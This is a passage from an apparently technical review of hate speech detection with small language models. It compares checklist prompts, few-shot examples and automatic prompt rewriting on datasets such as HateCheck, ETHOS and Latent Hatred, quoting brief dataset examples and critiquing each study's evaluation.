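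On three datasets, asking a separate question about each criterion significantly improved macro F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. The other 13 were inconclusive. On HateCheck, separate questions lowered macro F1 in 3 of 10 comparisons and improved it in none. The table gives the small models' macro F1, first with one label and then with separate questions. Decider and Bespoke-Nimble are Qwen models that their developers trained further to choose between listed answers.

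| Model | Learning from the Worst | Measuring Hate Speech | HateXplain | HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.479 → 0.534 | 0.220 → 0.578 | 0.416 → 0.456 | 0.483 → 0.411 |
| Decider 2B | 0.586 → 0.552 | 0.801 → 0.707 | 0.677 → 0.706 | 0.730 → 0.390 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.674 → 0.655 | 0.719 → 0.681 | 0.688 → 0.695 | 0.782 → 0.754 |
| Bespoke-Nimble 9B | 0.740 → 0.702 | 0.584 → 0.549 | 0.518 → 0.531 | 0.780 → 0.785 |
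| CoPE 9B | 0.826 → 0.824 | 0.676 → 0.667 | 0.641 → 0.637 | 0.936 → 0.940 |

The largest gain was for Qwen 2B on Measuring Hate Speech, where it started from a very low score. With one label, it flagged almost every comment and scored 0.220, while flagging nothing would have scored 0.431. The largest loss came from requiring both answers to be Yes. If a model answers each of two questions correctly for 90% of hateful posts and the errors are independent, it catches only 81% of them. Decider's recall on HateCheck fell much further, from 0.76 to 0.17.

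Paschalides and colleagues also tested whether changing the cutoff would help as much as asking separate questions. They kept the single question and used 200 labelled posts to choose a new cutoff for its score. For Qwen 4B, this raised macro F1 from 0.674 to 0.718 on Learning from the Worst and from 0.688 to 0.737 on HateXplain. Separate questions scored 0.655 and 0.695 on the same datasets. Across nine model-dataset pairs, separate questions were significantly better than the new cutoff in one and significantly worse in three.

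These experiments do not replicate the checklist, which has more questions, worked examples and a fitted tree. But they make it less likely that asking about each criterion separately is enough to explain gains as large as 0.19. The examples and the tree are more likely explanations.

Another possibility is that the model answers all ten questions from one general impression of the post. Combining the answers would then even out random errors and give a finer score than a single Yes or No, even if the individual criteria contributed nothing. Sending the questions separately keeps one answer from influencing the next, but the same impression could still shape all of them.

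Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, found signs that a small model may not reliably distinguish between criteria even when asked about each one separately. They asked four models about one criterion at a time, including whether a text has harmful intent and whether it gives usable instructions for causing harm. "How do I kill a person and get away with it?" meets the first criterion but not the second. On texts where the two criteria call for different answers, Qwen2.5 7B got both right in only 15% to 31% of cases, depending on the dataset. Random yes-or-no guesses would get both right in 25% of cases. The study covers harmful content in general, and its reference labels come from scores that GPT-4.1 assigned. In a sample of 200 texts, a majority of five human annotators agreed with the labels for harmful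 intent in 84% of cases and for usable instructions in 98%.

A developer can find out what helps by running four versions on the same posts and comparing their AUC:

1. The plain question.
2. One prompt with all ten criteria and the worked examples.
3. Ten separate prompts, with the number of Yes answers as the score.
4. Ten separate prompts with a fitted tree.

If the second version does as well as the fourth, one call per post is enough. If the third does as well as the fourth, the tree and its labelled data are unnecessary. A developer who wants the individual answers without paying for ten calls can ask for them all in one reply. *Rating the Raters* (2026) does this by putting a question about the target group and ten further items in a single prompt.

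### Which questions did the work

Girón and colleagues measured each question's importance by how much it lowered impurity across a decision tree. The question about dehumanisation ranked highest, followed by those about threat, slurs, endorsement and incitement. These five accounted for most of the total importance with every dataset and model. Slurs mattered more with larger models, possibly because small models don't recognise the less common ones.

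The wording of the slur question may also have hurt performance. The question covers negative stereotypes as well as slurs, but the worked answer for a post claiming that an immigrant group commits more crimes is "No explicit slur; just a negative claim". A small model that follows this example will miss stereotypes that the question is meant to catch.

The target question added little, although Girón and colleagues had expected it might act as a gate for the whole checklist. Their explanation is that the other questions already imply a target. In the invented example, the model would probably answer Yes to the target question for nearly all of the 30 posts it considers dehumanising, so the question would barely divide them further. This overlap is likely because questions 3 to 8 all refer to "a group" or "some group". Low importance therefore doesn't mean that the target criterion is unnecessary.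 Removing the question and refitting the trees would measure its contribution directly, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

In designs with fewer questions, the target criterion can account for most of the corrected errors. When Qwen 2B answered separate questions on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset, it corrected 1,255 false alarms. In 96% of them, it labelled the text abusive but found no protected target.

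*Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection* found the same with an older kind of model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. Goldzycher and Schneider's basic test was whether "That contains hate speech" follows from the post. They then tested further statements and combined the results with hand-written rules, without fitting anything to labelled posts. On ETHOS, cancelling the hate label when a post concerned no protected characteristic raised accuracy from 69.6% to 78.7%. All their rules together reached 79.6%, and the rule for dehumanising comparisons contributed nothing.

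The target rule lowers accuracy when posts name the group indirectly. On HateCheck, accuracy fell by 14.6 points on hate expressed through slurs and by 5 points on implicit derogation.

Goldzycher and Schneider's rule for quotations was more precise. The program cut out any text in quotation marks, checked whether it was hateful, and then tested whether the rest of the post supported it. On HateCheck, the rule raised accuracy from 0% to 100% for counter-speech that quotes hate. It changed nothing on ETHOS. When a post contains a quotation, the rule never checks whether the writer's own words are hateful. When they added that check, the whole gain on HateCheck disappeared.

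### Five disputed posts

Girón and colleagues argue that the checklist resists labelling errors because the tree's only inputs are the ten answers, so it can't adapt to individual mislabelled posts. Their evidence is five posts from Measuring Hate Speech on which the checklist and a fine-tuned model disagreed. The third column shows how many of the training posts in the same leaf as each post have the checklist's label.

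| Post | Checklist | Share in the leaf | Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women are worthless | Hateful | 60% | Hateful |
| People described with a racial slur are dirty | Hateful | 60% | Harmless |
| Song lyric with slurs and a killing | Harmless | 51% | Hateful |
| Sexual threat and insult in a personal quarrel | Harmless | 52% | Harmless |
| Argument about police, Muslims and a pride parade | Hateful | 57% | Harmless |

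Girón and colleagues agree with the checklist in all five cases. The dataset's labels match the checklist in two of them and the fine-tuned model in the other three. The shares are also so close to half that a slightly different tree could have reversed any of these labels.

The paper's discussion of the fourth post contradicts its table. The discussion describes a post with slurs that the dataset labelled hateful, but the table shows no slur and a label of harmless. The checklist and the dataset agree on this post, so it can't illustrate a labelling error. The model also answered Yes to the threat question, although that question is about groups and the post threatens one person.

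Two of the other verdicts are questionable. Girón and colleagues call the harmless label on the second post a clear mistake, but the post uses a spelling of the slur that is common in in-group speech, and the annotators may have read it that way. For the fifth post, the model answered Yes to the slur question because of words like "lunatics", which is not a slur for any group the post discusses. The paths make such errors easier to find than a single label would, but we can't tell from five hand-picked posts how often the checklist is right when the dataset is wrong.

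### Fine-tuned models and the cost of ten calls

Girón and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the labelled posts they used to fit the trees. The table gives AUC on test posts from the training dataset and average AUC over the four other datasets.

| Training data | Model | Same dataset: checklist | Same dataset: fine-tuned | Other datasets: checklist | Other datasets: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
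| Measuring Hate Speech | Llama 3B | 0.825 | 0.909 | 0.853 | 0.864 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Gemma 4B | 0.830 | 0.907 | 0.854 | 0.886 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Mistral 7B | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.885 | 0.890 |
| HateXplain | Llama 3B | 0.775 | 0.920 | 0.858 | 0.830 |
| HateXplain | Gemma 4B | 0.818 | 0.921 | 0.854 | 0.884 |
| HateXplain | Mistral 7B | 0.826 | 0.925 | 0.885 | 0.862 |
| hate_sp18 | Llama 3B | 0.868 | 0.940 | 0.843 | 0.827 |
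| hate_sp18 | Gemma 4B | 0.874 | 0.922 | 0.857 | 0.861 |
| hate_sp18 | Mistral 7B | 0.888 | 0.945 | 0.854 | 0.796 |

Fine-tuning always beat the checklist on the dataset it was trained on. On the other datasets, the checklist won four of the nine comparisons, all with Llama 3B or Mistral 7B fine-tuned on HateXplain or hate_sp18. It also lost all six comparisons with Llama 1B and the compressed 8B model, which the table leaves out.

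Girón and colleagues put more weight on relative AUC, a model's AUC on another dataset divided by its AUC on the training dataset. A low AUC on the training dataset raises this ratio. With Measuring Hate Speech as training data, the Llama 1B checklist has an average relative AUC of 108% and the fine-tuned model 99%, although their AUCs on the other datasets are 0.684 and 0.851. The highest average in the paper, 194%, belongs to DeBERTa, an older model whose training on HateXplain failed, leaving it with an AUC of 0.149 there, far worse than guessing.

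The time the checklist takes depends on the model. On one graphics card with 24 GB of memory, answering all ten questions took an average of 0.17 seconds per post for Llama 1B, 0.19 for Gemma 4B, 0.31 for Llama 3B, 0.46 for the compressed 8B model and 0.63 for Mistral 7B. At these speeds, a platform with a million posts a day would need three cards for Gemma 4B and eight for Mistral 7B. On an older card, Paschalides and colleagues measured a median of 0.184 seconds per post for Qwen 4B with one question and 0.344 with two.

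Girón and colleagues report that running the checklist on the 39,568 posts of Measuring Hate Speech took 3 hours 20 minutes with Llama 3B, while fine-tuning the model took 2 hours 10 minutes. Fine-tuning is done only once, and the model then needs one pass per post, while the checklist needs ten calls for every new post.

The checklist takes less work to update when the labelling rules change, because the developer can keep the stored answers and refit the tree in moments. That works only if the ten questions already cover the change. If a policy started to protect people because of their occupation, the developer would have to write a new rationale for the target question and have the model answer it again for every stored post.

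## Using labelled posts without training the model

A developer who has some labelled posts can use them without changing the model's weights. They can put a few in the prompt as examples, or have a program try many versions of the prompt and keep the one whose answers best match the labels. Both methods have large published gains, but part of those gains comes from how the researchers set up their tests.

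### Eight examples in the prompt

Bateni tested three models on all 3,728 HateCheck cases: Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. The prompt contained either no definition, HateCheck's own definition, or one written from the five criteria of Khurana and colleagues. Each version came either without examples or with eight, four hateful and four harmless, chosen in one of three ways:

- Random: a program draws eight cases once and uses them for every post.
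- Diverse: the program turns each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It groups the hateful cases into four clusters, does the same with the harmless ones, and takes the case closest to the centre of each cluster.
- Nearest: for each post, the program picks the four hateful and four harmless cases whose embeddings are most similar to the post's.

The program measures similarity as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b, which is (a · b) / (|a| × |b|). The value is close to 1 when two sentences mean nearly the same thing.

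The prompts alternated harmless and hateful examples, because the order of examples can affect a model's answers. They also included a note that the text was a benchmark item, not a request for harmful content. With up to four retries per post, only one of about 134,000 answers had no readable label, and the cause was a spelling mistake, not a refusal. The table shows macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

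| Examples | Definition | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75.0 | 83.1 | 80.2 |
| None | HateCheck's own | 82.5 | 83.1 | 80.0 |
| None | Five criteria | 82.0 | 80.9 | 79.2 |
| Random | None | 77.8 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| Random | HateCheck's own | 78.5 | 82.8 | 82.9 |
| Random | Five criteria | 77.6 | 83.2 | 82.1 |
| Diverse | None | 80.9 | 84.0 | 83.9 |
| Diverse | HateCheck's own | 80.0 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
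| Diverse | Five criteria | 78.7 | 83.4 | 80.9 |
| Nearest | None | 87.7 | 91.2 | 94.3 |
| Nearest | HateCheck's own | 84.1 | 91.0 | 93.3 |
| Nearest | Five criteria | 83.6 | 90.7 | 93.8 |

Averaged over models and definitions, macro F1 was 80.7 without examples, 81.4 with random ones, 81.9 with diverse ones and 90.0 with the nearest ones.

Definitions clearly helped only Gemma, and only when the prompt had no examples. In that setting, HateCheck's own definition raised Gemma's score by 7.5 points, and the five criteria raised it by 7.0. In every other setting, a definition either made no significant difference or lowered the score by up to 4.2 points.

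The benefits of definitions and examples were not additive. Gemma scored 82.5 with HateCheck's definition alone and 78.5 when the prompt also had eight random examples. Bateni suggests that the smallest model handles longer prompts poorly. But length can't be the only reason, because Gemma scored 84.1 with the same definition and eight nearest examples, a prompt of similar length. Llama gained about 3 to 4 points from random examples, and Qwen's score changed by 2.3 points at most.

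The random examples were a single draw of eight sentences, and each setting ran only once, so another draw could give different results. Bateni's significance test also treats cases from the same template as independent, so differences of about a point are less certain than the test suggests.

### Near-copies in the example pool

The score of 90.0 is inflated because the examples come from HateCheck itself. For "I hate women", the nearest hateful example is "I despise women" and the nearest harmless one is "Let me be clear: I don't hate women". The model only has to pick the example that the post resembles more, which requires little ability to recognise hate speech. Most posts on a real platform have no labelled near-copy.

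Excluding cases from the post's own template would not remove this pair, because "I hate" and "I despise" belong to different templates. Bateni suggests drawing the examples from another dataset or building a separate collection for them. Near-copies also make a definition redundant, so the finding that all three models did best with the nearest examples and no definition is weak evidence about definitions in general.

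Similar examples seem to help much less when the posts are real comments. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Prompt Optimization*, tested six prompts on ETHOS with Doubao-Pro, a commercial model from ByteDance. Adding five similar examples to each prompt changed the F1 score by −0.8 to +1.5 points. But the prompts already scored 93.0 or more without examples, which left little room for improvement.

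### Which posts the small models still get wrong

Across Bateni's 36 runs, the models wrongly flagged 32.4% of the harmless cases on average and missed 4.1% of the hateful ones. The false-alarm rate varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. The best run, which used Llama with the nearest examples and no definition, wrongly flagged 7.9% of the harmless cases and missed 3.6% of the hateful ones. The table shows the ten types of case with the lowest average accuracy, next to published results for a BERT model that HateCheck's creators fine-tuned.

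| Type of case | Correct label | Average of the 36 runs | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse of an individual | Harmless | 22.8% | 27.7% |
| Abuse of an unprotected group, such as a profession | Harmless | 33.6% | 35.5% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Harmless | 38.5% | 26.6% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | Harmless | 43.1% | 29.1% |
| Reclaimed slurs | Harmless | 64.2% | 39.5% |
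| Negated hate | Harmless | 79.3% | 12.8% |
| Profanity without hate | Harmless | 84.5% | 99.0% |
| Abuse of objects | Harmless | 86.1% | 87.7% |
| Harmless words that look like slurs | Harmless | 86.2% | 66.7% |
| Hate expressed through slurs | Hateful | 88.6% | 60.4% |

Nine of the ten types are harmless. The prompted models handle negation far better than BERT did, but both do badly on the first two types, which meet every criterion except the one about the target. The prompted models flagged most insults to individuals, even though the prompt in two thirds of the runs included a definition that requires the target to be a protected group.

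The choice of examples may be part of the reason. The harmless examples include "Gay people are fantastic" and "Black people are beautiful" in the random set, and "Disabled people are wonderful beings" in the diverse set. Neither set contains an insult to an individual or to a profession. Praise for a group is easy to tell from hate, so these examples show the model little about where the boundary lies. The clusters used to build the diverse set mostly separate posts by target group rather than by type of case, which explains why it did little better than the random set. A developer could instead choose examples of the types of post that the model gets wrong, such as a plain insult to one person and counter-speech that quotes hate, though Bateni did not test this.

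The examples add little computing time. All 36 runs took about 6.5 hours on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory, or roughly 0.17 seconds per post. The nearest-example method must also embed each new post and search the collection of examples.

### Examples in eight languages

In *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) used real posts in eight languages other than English and translated versions of HateCheck in seven of them. They tried many prompts, including a plain question, a definition, step-by-step reasoning, the role of a community moderator, and a request to translate the post first. Some prompts included labelled posts from the training data as examples, usually five. The table shows the best macro F1 for each language, first without examples and then with them.

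| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, real posts | Qwen2.5 7B, real posts | Llama 3.1 8B, HateCheck | Qwen2.5 7B, HateCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 63.1 → 68.9 | 64.8 → 68.9 | 86.4 → 87.4 | 84.4 → 86.4 |
| Portuguese | 70.8 → 73.7 | 73.4 → 72.6 | 83.4 → 86.6 | 82.2 → 84.1 |
| Hindi | 52.1 → 54.9 | 53.8 → 49.6 | 65.3 → 65.4 | 65.4 → 65.9 |
| Arabic | 62.7 → 64.7 | 70.6 → 67.4 | 64.0 → 68.0 | 70.4 → 71.9 |
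| French | 55.2 → 51.5 | 55.6 → 52.2 | 84.6 → 84.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 |
| Italian | 75.9 → 76.2 | 73.3 → 76.6 | 78.5 → 83.0 | 78.4 → 84.2 |
| German | 50.2 → 75.2 | 50.2 → 77.6 | 83.3 → 89.7 | 82.6 → 86.6 |
| Turkish | 76.2 → 81.8 | 75.9 → 77.0 | – | – |

On HateCheck, examples raised the score in 13 of 14 comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. On real posts, they raised it in 11 of 16. With German excluded, Llama gained an average of 2.3 points on real posts and Qwen lost 0.5. Each score comes from the best of many prompts, so differences of a point or two may come from picking the best prompt.

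The German result is the exception. The dataset is adversarial, with posts meant to fool detectors, and without examples both models scored about as well as guessing. The examples may have helped them learn what that dataset counts as hate speech, or may only have changed how readily they flag posts. Macro F1 alone can't show which happened. Another model, Aya 101, reached 67.5 without any examples, so part of the gain may reflect the two models' especially low starting scores.

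Ghorbanpour and colleagues also estimated when training a model works better than prompting. They fine-tuned two small multilingual classifiers, which beat the best prompts on real posts in five of the eight languages, by 14 points in Spanish and 11 in Turkish. On HateCheck, the same classifiers lost in every language, and in Hindi they scored 25 against 66 for the prompted models. Fine-tuning overtook prompting on real posts at about 100 to 200 labelled posts in Spanish, 300 to 400 in Hindi and 600 to 700 in German. A developer who has several hundred labelled posts from the platform where the detector will run should therefore try fine-tuning, but also test the fine-tuned model on posts unlike the training data.

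### Having a model rewrite the prompt

Labelled posts can also guide changes to the instructions themselves. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, presented a method called ProTeGi and used ETHOS as one of four test datasets. Several later studies also used ETHOS, which made it a standard test for automatic rewriting. ProTeGi works in a loop:

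1. The program runs the current prompt on 64 labelled posts and collects the mistakes.
2. It shows a model the prompt and four of the mistakes, and asks for four reasons why the prompt might have caused them.
3. For each reason, it asks the model to write an improved prompt, and then to paraphrase that prompt twice.
4. It tests a sample of the new prompts on labelled posts and keeps the best four.
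5. It repeats the process with those four, for six rounds in total.

The researchers call the criticism in step 2 a "gradient", by analogy with ordinary training, where a gradient shows how to change the model's weights to reduce errors.

Testing every new prompt on every post would be expensive, so step 4 spends more tests on promising prompts. The program repeatedly tests the prompt with the highest value of

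Q + c × √(log t / N)

where Q is the prompt's average score so far, N the number of posts it has labelled, t the number of rounds of testing, and c a constant that the researchers set to 2. The second term is large for prompts with few tests, which keeps the program from dropping a good prompt after a few unlucky posts.

### From one question to a list of criteria

For ETHOS, ProTeGi started with "Is the following text hate speech?", a request for Yes or No, and two labelled examples. The model was GPT-3.5, which is far larger than the small models in this report. One of its mistakes was to flag a comment that ETHOS labels harmless. The comment complained that a man in New Zealand would get at most 27 years in prison, and asked whether the reason was that Muslim lives don't matter. The model's criticism was that the prompt assumed hate speech is always explicit. The rewritten prompt asks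 whether the text targets a group because of religion, gender or another personal characteristic.

This definition states the target criterion but omits hostility, so a friendly remark about a religious group might also qualify. Pryzant and colleagues acknowledge that the model ignored the criticism and redefined hate speech from its own knowledge.

The rewriting improved ETHOS scores only slightly over the rounds, which the researchers attribute to a starting prompt that already suited the task. Over 12 repetitions, ProTeGi averaged 0.95 and a simpler method that only paraphrases prompts averaged 0.94, a difference of one or two of the 150 test comments. The main results also somewhat overstate what a developer could expect, because the researchers report the best test score among the final candidates, and a developer without test labels wouldn't know which candidate that was.

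*Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) produced a full list of criteria from a similar starting point, "Determine whether a text contains hate speech". The program keeps 50 sets of prompts. It picks two at random, compares them on 100 labelled posts, and overwrites the worse one with an altered copy of the better one. PaLM 2-L, a large Google language model, makes the alterations, following instructions that the program also evolves.

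The result was a pair of long prompts that the model applied one after the other. The first lists signs of hate speech: derogatory or dehumanising words for a group, negative generalisations, incitement to hatred or violence, and a wish for the group's extermination or removal. The second prompt has three steps:

1. Identify the target group.
2. Identify the harmful speech, which can be threatening, abusive or derogatory.
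3. Evaluate the context, such as the speaker's intent, the audience, and the time and place.

Accuracy rose from 80% to 89%. Even on a test set of only 200 comments, this gain would exceed the margin of error of about seven points.

These steps cover the same ground as the families described earlier (target, insult, threat and context), probably because PaLM 2-L's training data included many definitions of hate speech. Parts of the list suit ETHOS poorly, because an isolated comment doesn't show its audience, time or place. The second prompt adds that humorous or satirical speech may not count as hate speech. ETHOS includes comments from the RoastMe community, so this exemption may fit the dataset better than an ordinary platform, where "just joking" is a common excuse.

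### Rewriting prompts for small models

In *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation*, Hazman, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested automatic prompt rewriting on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Their starting prompt for ETHOS already contained the first Promptbreeder list, almost word for word, and five training comments similar to the one being classified. They did not test a prompt without the list, so the study doesn't show whether criteria evolved for a large model help small ones.

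The program represents each candidate prompt as a series of edits to the starting prompt. It can swap, delete or duplicate words, phrases and sentences, replace words with synonyms, and ask the model to paraphrase or shorten a passage. A formal grammar ensures that every series of edits is valid. In each of 20 generations, the program tests 50 candidates on 20 random training comments each, which takes about 20,000 model calls in total. A second stage, called local search, makes small changes to the best candidate's edits and tests the 50 most promising variants on 300 comments each, which takes another 15,000 calls.

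The researchers compared the results with those of three other methods. PromptWizard and OPRO have the model rewrite the prompt, much as ProTeGi does, while RL-Prompt searches for extra words to append. The table shows accuracy on 300 ETHOS comments that the searches had not used.

| Prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 70.3% | 39.1% | 83.0% |
| After the grammar-guided search | 71.0% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
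| After the local search | 77.3% | 81.3% | 83.7% |
| PromptWizard | 78.0% | 58.7% | 68.0% |
| OPRO | 59.7% | 27.6% | 0.0% |
| RL-Prompt | 25.0% | 4.7% | 83.5% |

Llama 3 8B's 42-point gain is the most striking, but it probably has little to do with recognising hate. The starting prompt was 39% accurate, while a detector that flags nothing would be about 57% accurate, because that share of ETHOS comments is harmless. Such low accuracy on a yes-or-no task suggests that many answers had no readable label. The starting prompt required a strict output format and referred to "Hints" and "Task Constraints" that it didn't contain. A developer could have fixed much of this by hand.

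The 0.0% occurred because OPRO's rewritten prompt told Gemma to answer "Positive" or "Negative" instead of the two labels that the scoring program accepted. The same thing happened when Hazman and colleagues reran it three times. When they used OPRO with a 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy on ETHOS rose slightly, from 89.0% to 89.7%. Small models seem to be poor at rewriting their own prompts, so a developer may do better to have a larger model write the candidate prompts and use the small model only to test them.

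For Llama 3.2 3B, the improvement is 21 more correct labels out of 300. This exceeds the margin of error if the two prompts disagree on fewer than 115 comments, which is likely but not certain. Nearly all of the gain came from the second stage. For Gemma, 35,000 model calls produced two more correct labels, which is well within sampling error.

These edits can't add a criterion. Hazman and colleagues note that their method has no operation for introducing new information, so any improvement came from the wording, the order and the choice of examples. The selection is also noisy because each candidate is tested on only 20 comments. At 75% accuracy, the standard error is almost 10 percentage points, so a mediocre prompt can easily score best in a round by luck.

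### Near-perfect scores on ETHOS

The highest ETHOS scores come from two studies that used Doubao-Pro to label the comments and GPT-4o to write the prompts. Yan and colleagues improved on ProTeGi by storing every useful criticism instead of discarding it after one round. Each criticism has a priority score s between 0 and 1, which the program updates after using it:

new s = (1 − β) × old s + β × I

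I is 1 if the new prompt did better and 0 otherwise, and β sets how fast the score changes. The program uses criticisms with high scores more often and deletes those that fall below a threshold. The method, ERM, needed about half as many rounds as ProTeGi and reached an F1 of 98.0 on 200 ETHOS comments.

*ELPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) combines several ways of writing prompts, then labels each comment by a weighted vote of the best prompts. One of these ways is to find the comments that the most prompts got wrong and ask for a prompt that handles them. ELPO reached an F1 of 98.4 on 217 comments, compared with 93.0 for a simple hand-written prompt and 97.0 for ProTeGi. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the process lowered the score to 84.5.

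If 43% of the 217 comments are hateful, as in ETHOS overall, these F1 scores correspond to about 3 mistakes for ELPO, 6 for ProTeGi and 13 for the simple prompt. ELPO's lead over the simple prompt is too large for chance alone, but chance could easily produce its three-comment lead over ProTeGi.

The comparison is less reliable for two reasons. The scores for the other methods are identical to those in the earlier paper by Yan and colleagues, although the two papers describe different test sets, so ELPO and the other methods may not have labelled the same comments. The published procedure also tunes the voting weights on the test data. This hardly matters on ETHOS, where equal weights scored 98.3, but on Arabic sarcasm the tuned weights scored 92.3 and equal weights 85.7. Voting also multiplies the computation, because the model must label each post once for every prompt.

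A score of 98 is suspiciously high for ETHOS. The dataset's kappa of 0.81 implies that two annotators agree on about 91% of the comments. As with hate_sp18, that agreement rate is a rough ceiling on scores, although a majority vote is more reliable than one annotator. The test sets may also be easier than ETHOS as a whole. Yan and colleagues used 640 of the 998 comments for training and testing, and ELPO used 517. If the omitted comments include many that the annotators disagreed on, that would help to explain why a simple prompt already scores 93.

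### Checking for fit to the ETHOS labels

Testing a rewritten prompt on held-back ETHOS comments shows whether it works on new ETHOS comments. It can't show whether the prompt has adapted to the dataset's labelling habits, because the held-back comments come from the same annotators and websites. The searches are prone to this because the only hate speech data they use is a few hundred ETHOS labels. In the ProTeGi example, a single label on the comment about Muslims was enough to produce a new definition. None of the five studies tested its rewritten ETHOS prompt on another hate speech dataset.

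A developer can run this test by freezing the rewritten prompt and scoring both it and the original on hate_sp18, HateCheck and recent posts from the platform. If the gain appears only on ETHOS, the new wording mostly reflects how the ETHOS annotators label posts. Reading the new prompt also helps, because a missing hostility criterion or a broad exemption for jokes is easy to spot.

Researchers can also use the same labelled posts to choose a new cutoff for the original prompt, as Paschalides and colleagues did. A rewritten prompt is worth the extra computation only if it outperforms the original prompt with the new cutoff.

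## Implicit hate

Most criteria describe what a post does openly, such as using a slur or calling for a group's exclusion. In implicit hate, the writer leaves readers to infer the insult, so a model has to work out what the post implies before applying the criteria. A model that skips this step may miss the hate, or it may flag any post that mentions a minority group near an unpleasant topic.

### The step that criteria leave out

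An invented post reads: "The town hall has hired a Ruritanian treasurer. I hope somebody counted the petty cash first." Most readers would take it to mean that Ruritanians steal. The table shows how the example prompt's four criteria apply to the post's literal words and to that implied statement.

| Criterion | Literal words | Implied statement |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Unclear: the post names a nationality but attacks nobody openly | Met: nationality |
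| Insult | Not met: no slur, general claim or comparison | Met: members in general are dishonest |
| Threat | Not met | Not met |
| Context | Unclear: no open hostility to judge | Met: the writer means it |
| Label | No | Yes |

The label depends on the insult criterion. To apply it here, a model has to recognize that a treasurer's nationality is irrelevant to petty cash, then identify the stereotype that connects the two. A model that flags any post mentioning a nationality next to missing money would label this one correctly, but it would also flag "The Ruritanian treasurer found the missing petty cash."

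Criteria can direct a model to look for hidden meanings, but they don't explain what those meanings are. This may be why the sentence on implicit hate that Melis and colleagues tested helped Mistral but made Llama wrongly flag even more text as hateful.

### What the Latent Hatred dataset contains

The usual test set for implicit hate comes from *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021). The researchers collected tweets that prominent accounts of US hate groups posted between 2015 and 2017, and removed those with slurs or swear words. Crowdworkers sorted about 19,000 of the rest into explicit hate (933), implicit hate (4,909) and not hateful. Three trained research assistants then sorted the implicit posts into six types. Because some types were rare, the researchers added more examples of them, partly from other datasets, which brought the number of implicit posts to 6,346.

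| Type | What the post does | Example | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | Presents the majority as the real victim of racism | "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist" | 1,538 |
| Incitement to violence | Celebrates the in-group's power or praises hate groups | "Hitler was Germany – Germans shall rise again!" | 1,269 |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | Links a group to crime or terrorism, or spreads falsehoods such as Holocaust denial | A mock appeal to Black people in Chicago to stop killing one another | 1,133 |
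| Inferiority | Implies that a group is worth less | "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white" | 863 |
| Irony | Attacks a group through sarcasm or humour | "Horrors... Disney will be forced into hiring Americans" | 797 |
| Threats and intimidation | Implies harm or a loss of rights | "All immigration of non-whites should be ended" | 666 |

The other 80 posts fit none of the six types.

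Some of these posts don't meet the example prompt's criteria even when a model interprets them correctly. The tweet about Hitler praises an ideology without insulting or threatening a particular group, and the grievance example complains of unfair treatment. White grievance and incitement make up 44% of the implicit posts. To catch such posts, a developer has to add a criterion, such as one that counts praise for a hate group or its ideology as hostility.

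The labels are also less certain than those of HateCheck. All three crowdworkers agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets, and the assistants' kappa for the six types was between 0.55 and 0.61. The assistants rejected 756 of the 4,909 posts that crowdworkers had called implicit hate, or about 15%. Some copies of the data probably still include these posts. *What's in a phrase?* (Im, 2025), an Amsterdam master's thesis, found 754 posts labelled implicit hate with no type and left them out of its tests.

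### Over-flagging in older models

In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B, the larger Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 on 1,200 posts from Latent Hatred; 1,200 from SBIC, a collection of social media posts annotated with the stereotypes they imply; and 260 statements about minority groups from ToxiGen, written by GPT-3. Half of each set was hateful, and the researchers had removed texts containing profanity. Every prompt included six labelled examples.

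The researchers compared five prompt wordings, and the table shows the results on Latent Hatred. The first figure in each cell is the share of hateful posts that the model flagged. The second is the share of harmless posts that it flagged, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Wording | Llama 2 7B | Mixtral 8x7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no | 80% / 46% | 83% / 61% | 63% / 20% |
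| Choose A (yes) or B (no) | 69% / 43% | 100% / 93% | 76% / 32% |
| Fill in "hateful" or "neutral" | 93% / 63% | 100% / 99% | 69% / 25% |
| Yes or no, then explain | 61% / 33% | 81% / 51% | 72% / 26% |
| Yes or no, then name the target | 84% / 56% | 81% / 53% | 66% / 22% |

The first Llama 2 cell is uncertain because the published F1 score doesn't match the precision and recall.

The gap between the two figures is 43 to 46 points for GPT-3.5 with every wording. For Llama 2 it is 26 to 30 points, apart from the uncertain cell. So the wording mostly changed how readily these two models flagged posts, with little effect on how well they told hateful posts from harmless ones.

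Similar F1 scores can hide very different behavior. With the A-or-B wording, Mixtral flagged almost everything and had an F1 of 0.68, while GPT-3.5 with the yes-or-no question flagged far fewer harmless posts and had an F1 of 0.69. Flagging every post in a set that is half hateful gives an F1 of 0.67. On ToxiGen, Mixtral with the same A-or-B wording flagged only 16% of the hateful statements and none of the harmless ones.

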